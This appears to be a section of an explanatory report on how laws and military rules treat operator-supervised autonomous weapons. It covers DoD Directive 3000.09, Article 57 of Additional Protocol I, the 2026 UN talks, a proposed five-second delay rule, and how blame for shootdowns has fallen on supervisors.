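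## Do laws and military rules separate supervised weapons from unsupervised ones?

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, uses the term "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" for a weapon with a person on the loop. The definition requires a design that lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon malfunctions.

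The directive still classes such a weapon as autonomous, because it can select and engage targets without further input once someone switches it on. Supervision mainly changes who must approve the weapon.

### Lighter review for the fastest weapons

Two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and senior officials must approve them again before troops receive them. Supervised weapons need only the ordinary procurement process if they fire at equipment, not people, to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases, ships or vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version of the rules also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

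An unsupervised version of the same gun would need the senior approvals, so the directive does separate the two. But it does so in the situations where supervisors have the least time. The exemption makes sense when the target is a shell, but it applies regardless of what else is in the sky, and military usage counts a crewed aircraft as materiel.

The exemption also covers "networked" defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects. Scharre supports today's supervised defences partly because their crews are close enough to disable the machine by hand, but a supervisor connected through a network might not be.

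Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to mines at all, although they are the oldest weapons that fire with everyone out of the loop.

### Does a window of seconds meet the definition?

The definition contains no number of seconds. It depends on how much damage is unacceptable, which the directive leaves to officials and commanders.

Suppose they could accept at most two wrongful engagements. By the earlier estimate of 1 + *r* × *D* wrongful engagements, people would have 30 seconds to notice and stop a failure in a weapon that makes two engagements a minute, and three seconds in one that makes twenty. If even one wrongful engagement would be unacceptable, as with an airliner, the supervisor has to stop the first shot, and two seconds is almost never enough time for that.

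By this reading, a C-RAM firing at shells over an empty field can meet the definition even if its crew has only half a second to intervene, because they can stop it before it does much harm. The same gun may not meet it near an airport. But the definition treats supervision as a property of the design, so the weapon would be classified the same way in both places.

The word "designed" is also a problem, because a weapon could have a working stop control and a crew that never uses it in time. The directive requires realistic testing and makes the armed services certify that operators have been trained, but it sets no minimum share of wrongful engagements that crews must stop in those tests.

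One requirement is that the controls clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself. A Patriot display that met this requirement might have helped prevent a mistake in April 2003 by reminding the tactical director that readying the launchers would let them fire.

### The 2026 revision

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update the directive, until 3 September, and called for a review every year. In late September, Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report, described the revision as still under way. No new version appears to have been published by late November, which leaves the 2023 definitions in place.

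People outside the Pentagon can't easily tell how it applies those definitions. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about its reviews of particular weapons. Nobody outside knows whether officials have ever rejected a weapon because its supervisor had too little time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

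In April, the Pentagon approved a revision to its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, and Bloomberg obtained the text. According to Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision anticipates a shift from current systems, in which a person initiates the action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. The revision adds that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

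A Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, unless shooting at a missile doesn't count as a critical decision. The official also said that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This could be true of AI even though older weapons with fixed rules do select and strike targets by themselves.

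DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who was already telling the Senate in 2020 that his command, responsible for defending North America, had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to decide fast enough. DiNapoli would judge weapons by meaningful human control, which people could establish by various means at different stages. A supervisor could be one source of that control, but the label "on the loop" would not show whether a weapon was under it.

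### The duty to call off an attack

The law of war applies to a weapon whatever it is called. Its main rule on stopping an attack is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Armed forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, considers a version of this duty binding on everyone through custom. That version requires each side to do "everything feasible" to call off such an attack.

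The duty under Article 57 covers defensive as well as offensive fire, because the treaty's definition of an attack includes both. It protects civilians, so it would apply to an airliner that a missile defence had mistaken for a threat. It doesn't protect friendly soldiers, so the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 raise questions of safety and discipline more than of Article 57.

A supervisor's duty to cancel an attack depends on what the supervisor can know and do. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the duty applies only to people with the authority and the "practical possibility" to cancel. A supervisor with half a second to act has the authority but hardly the possibility, so failing to stop a particular shot wouldn't breach the duty. A supervisor with nine seconds, watching a track that follows an airline route and transmits a civilian code, would have to stop the shot.

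The legal case for halting a weapon after its first mistake is stronger than the case for vetoing every shot. Once a gun has fired at one airliner, the fault is apparent, and a supervisor who leaves it running near other civilian aircraft cannot claim there was too little time to act. Without a human supervisor, nobody could suspend the attack, however clear the mistake became.

Article 57 also imposes duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, who have more time. They must do everything feasible to check their targets, and must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. A captain who turns on automatic fire, knowing that nobody can veto a shot in time, has to rely on checks made beforehand, such as the Aegis practice of running the firing rules against real traffic with the weapons blocked. A short override window makes the earlier decision more important, but doesn't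 by itself make the attack illegal.

Artillery shells are lawful even though nobody can recall them, which counts against reading Article 57 as a ban on any weapon that people can't stop. A critic who favors that reading can answer that a shell lands within a minute or so on a place someone chose, whereas the situation can change while a Harpy searches for a target. The longer a weapon operates unsupervised, the more its user has to know in advance, and at some point no one could honestly claim to know enough.

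A much older treaty, the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, did make continued control a condition. It bans floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Diplomats could not have each mine supervised, so they limited how long it could stay dangerous. A similar time limit would work for many unsupervised weapons today.

### A weapon that cannot be stopped

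China's position comes closest to drawing the line between on the loop and out of the loop. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- No person intervenes or controls them at any point in carrying out the task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
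- They learn on their own and extend their abilities beyond what people expect.

In 2022 China used similar characteristics to describe "unacceptable" weapons. A weapon with any working stop control would lack the third characteristic, even if the supervisor had only half a second to use the control. If a weapon must have all five characteristics, the definition excludes almost everything in service. The Harpy, for example, can't be recalled, but it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. China could accept a ban on these terms and give up very little.

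The ICRC uses a wider definition, under which an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone activates it. This includes many existing air defences. In 2021 the ICRC said states should ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The restrictions would limit the types of target and the duration, area and situations of use. They would also require effective human supervision, with "timely intervention and deactivation".

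A stop control that works too late wouldn't count as "timely", a problem that China's test doesn't cover. The ICRC didn't set a time limit for the word. A strict reading would rule out a Phalanx firing at a supersonic missile. If the word applies to the attack as a whole, the gun would be allowed as long as the crew could switch it off before it did much more damage.

| Test | Phalanx against a supersonic missile | Harpy after launch |
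|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: operators can stop engagements before damage is unacceptable | Probably supervised, if later shots count | Unsupervised, so it would need senior approval |
| China: nobody can terminate the weapon | Doesn't fit, because the crew can switch it off | Fits, but lacks other characteristics on the list |
| ICRC: timely intervention and deactivation | Doubtful for the first shot, possible for later ones | Appears to fail |

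The answers differ more on the Phalanx than on the Harpy. Nobody disputes that the Harpy's operators lose the ability to intervene, but the answer for the Phalanx depends on whether "intervention" means stopping the current shot or the next one.

### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 a group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. A weapon that nobody could stop after launch might meet all these conditions.

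The group went further in September 2026, but changes made in the final hours of its session weakened the result. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, based on the Washington Post's reporting, the American and Russian delegations got several safeguards removed. One would have required a person to verify a target identified by AI before a strike. Others concerned predictable and reliable operation and the ethics of using AI in combat. Adevărul adds that the two delegations pressed for changes behind closed doors for about 15 hours on the last day, and that smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments.

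The deleted clause on verification would have required more than supervision. If a person has to check each target before the strike, the weapon must wait for that person, which puts them in the loop. The clause might not have covered a Phalanx, whose computer follows fixed rules. For weapons that use AI to identify targets, it would have made a distinction that the draft no longer makes, between needing a person's approval to strike and letting a person veto the strike.

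How the talks describe the weapons also matters. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes them as systems that can select and engage targets "without human intervention in those functions". A Patriot in automatic mode fits that description if its supervisor could intervene but doesn't. A government that wanted to exempt supervised weapons could argue that the power to veto is a form of intervention. Under the American directive, that power doesn't take a weapon out of the autonomous category.

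In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for treaty negotiations. The convention's review conference met in Geneva the following month and ended early on 21 November. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. About 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

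The compromise gives the experts two more years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that delegates chose the verb "develop" because some objected to "negotiate". The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

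The conference president expects the work to sort weapons into those that states can prohibit and those they can only regulate. Supervised air defences would presumably fall into the second group, since many governments own them and even the ICRC would restrict rather than ban them. The rules may therefore specify what supervision has to achieve, which neither the American directive nor the Chinese list does in any detail.

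### Five seconds by statute

ARI's proposal is the clearest attempt to quantify supervision. It would have Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The rule would apply by default to decisions about people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when the engagement isn't time-critical. Defences against incoming munitions would be exempt. Commanders could waive the rule for operational need or require a longer delay, for example where many civilians live or where a type of target is easy to misidentify.

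ARI takes the number from the driving studies, which support its three-second lower limit much better than its claim that returns diminish after seven seconds. ARI's more modest claim, that a person needs some time to judge anything, is hard to dispute.

ARI takes most seriously the objection that China or Russia could field weapons without a delay and shoot first. It answers that American forces already operate with delays, such as those from slow data links, and that the exemptions cover the urgent cases. How much a delay matters depends heavily on the target. A jet-powered drone flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers about 830 metres in five seconds, which matters little if radar has tracked it for 100 kilometres. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers about 3.4 kilometres in that time, roughly the range of a Phalanx.

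ARI cites Aegis and Patriot as fast systems that still leave supervisors a window in "the low single-digit seconds". Most such windows would be shorter than the proposed minimum, so these weapons would either need an exemption for use against aircraft, where a mistake does the most harm, or have to become slower.

The rule would also not protect against large numbers of simultaneous engagements. If the software recommends 20 at once, all 20 five-second periods run at the same time, so one supervisor has on average a quarter of a second for each. The rule would also have to limit the number of engagements per supervisor.

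The proposal also does not specify whether the weapon should fire or wait for approval when the five seconds end. In the earlier model, a five-second window let through 89% of wrongful engagements if the weapon fired by default, but only 25% if it waited for approval. A law that set only the delay would leave that more important choice to the designer.

Armed forces could also comply with ARI's five-second minimum without anyone thinking. Israeli reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza, four times the minimum. ARI insists that five seconds is a floor and not a goal, but officials under pressure often treat a legal minimum as enough. The minimum would still be worth having for weapons that attack people or vehicles, since it would rule out the worst cases and be easy to check from a weapon's logs.

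Congress is also considering other rules. A Senate panel had approved some on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Who takes the blame?

In 2019 the governments in the UN talks agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They did not specify which people. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has argued that responsibility often falls on the wrong ones. She coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Douer and Meyer use. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish writes that the operator closest to an automated system can likewise protect the system and its makers by taking the blame.

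One of her examples is the accident at Three Mile Island. An indicator in the control room showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but not whether the valve had closed. The operators wrongly concluded that it had, and much of the later blame fell on them. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who seldom flew by hand at that height had to take over at once.

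A supervisor on the loop of a fast weapon seems an obvious candidate for this role. A commander can point to the person at the console as proof of human control before an accident, and as the person responsible after it. The table compares this idea with four shootdowns.

| Case | Position of the person | Time available | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | in the loop | about 3 minutes 40 seconds | did not punish the captain |
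| Tornado, 2003 | probably in the loop | about a minute | found no negligence |
| F/A-18, 2003 | on the loop | the missile's time in flight | an Army board recommended a reprimand |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | probably in the loop | about a minute between launches | relieved the captain of command |

Blame did not increase with the time available, which fits Elish's argument. The captain of the Vincennes had the most time, and he kept his command and later received a medal for his service in it. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case probably had the least, and he was the one a board recommended for a reprimand.

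The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, killing two airmen, would have been easy to blame for the system's failures, although the software's criteria and the missing communications were mostly beyond the crew's control. Yet US Central Command found no negligence, and the British board listed failures across the whole system. Investigators can evidently look beyond the person closest to the failure, at least when that person followed the rules of engagement.

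The dispute between the Army board and Hawley over the tactical director depends on when he could have known that a missile was heading for a friendly aircraft. The override window opens when a supervisor *can* know of an engagement, so the board could say that the director had a chance to abort and missed it. But a man who thinks he has only prepared his launchers isn't looking for a missile to abort, and the Army had trained him on a system whose modes made that mistake easy. It would have made more sense to reprimand him for ordering the launchers readied than for failing to abort, though even that would have left out the people who chose the settings.

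Supervision creates a kind of fault that can't exist without it. Additional Protocol I requires states to deal with breaches that result when someone fails to act despite a duty to do so. A supervisor who saw an airliner on the display, had time to stop the engagement and did nothing could be in breach. Criminal punishment would be much harder, because the gravest offences in the treaty require wilful conduct and few people who miss a six-second window do so wilfully. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do in either case.

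Civilian courts have been less forgiving of supervisors. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Accident investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Unlike the tactical director, she could have seen the danger by looking up, so she bore some fault, but the company had designed a job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

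With no supervisor to blame, investigators would have to look at the commander who switched the weapon on and the officials who approved it, who had hours or years to decide. That makes accountability easier with an unsupervised weapon, provided that someone does investigate them. A supervised weapon could have the same advantage if armed forces recorded in advance what they expected the supervisor to be able to stop. An inquiry could then compare that record with how many seconds the supervisor had, and could use something like Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility to estimate how much influence the job allowed the supervisor.

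Blame also affects how supervisors behave. Amoroso and colleagues expect operators to hesitate to override a machine because they fear punishment for doing so wrongly. The reprimand recommended in 2003 would have shown officers that they can also be punished for letting the machine continue. A crew that expects punishment for either mistake will worry about the one its superiors punished most recently.
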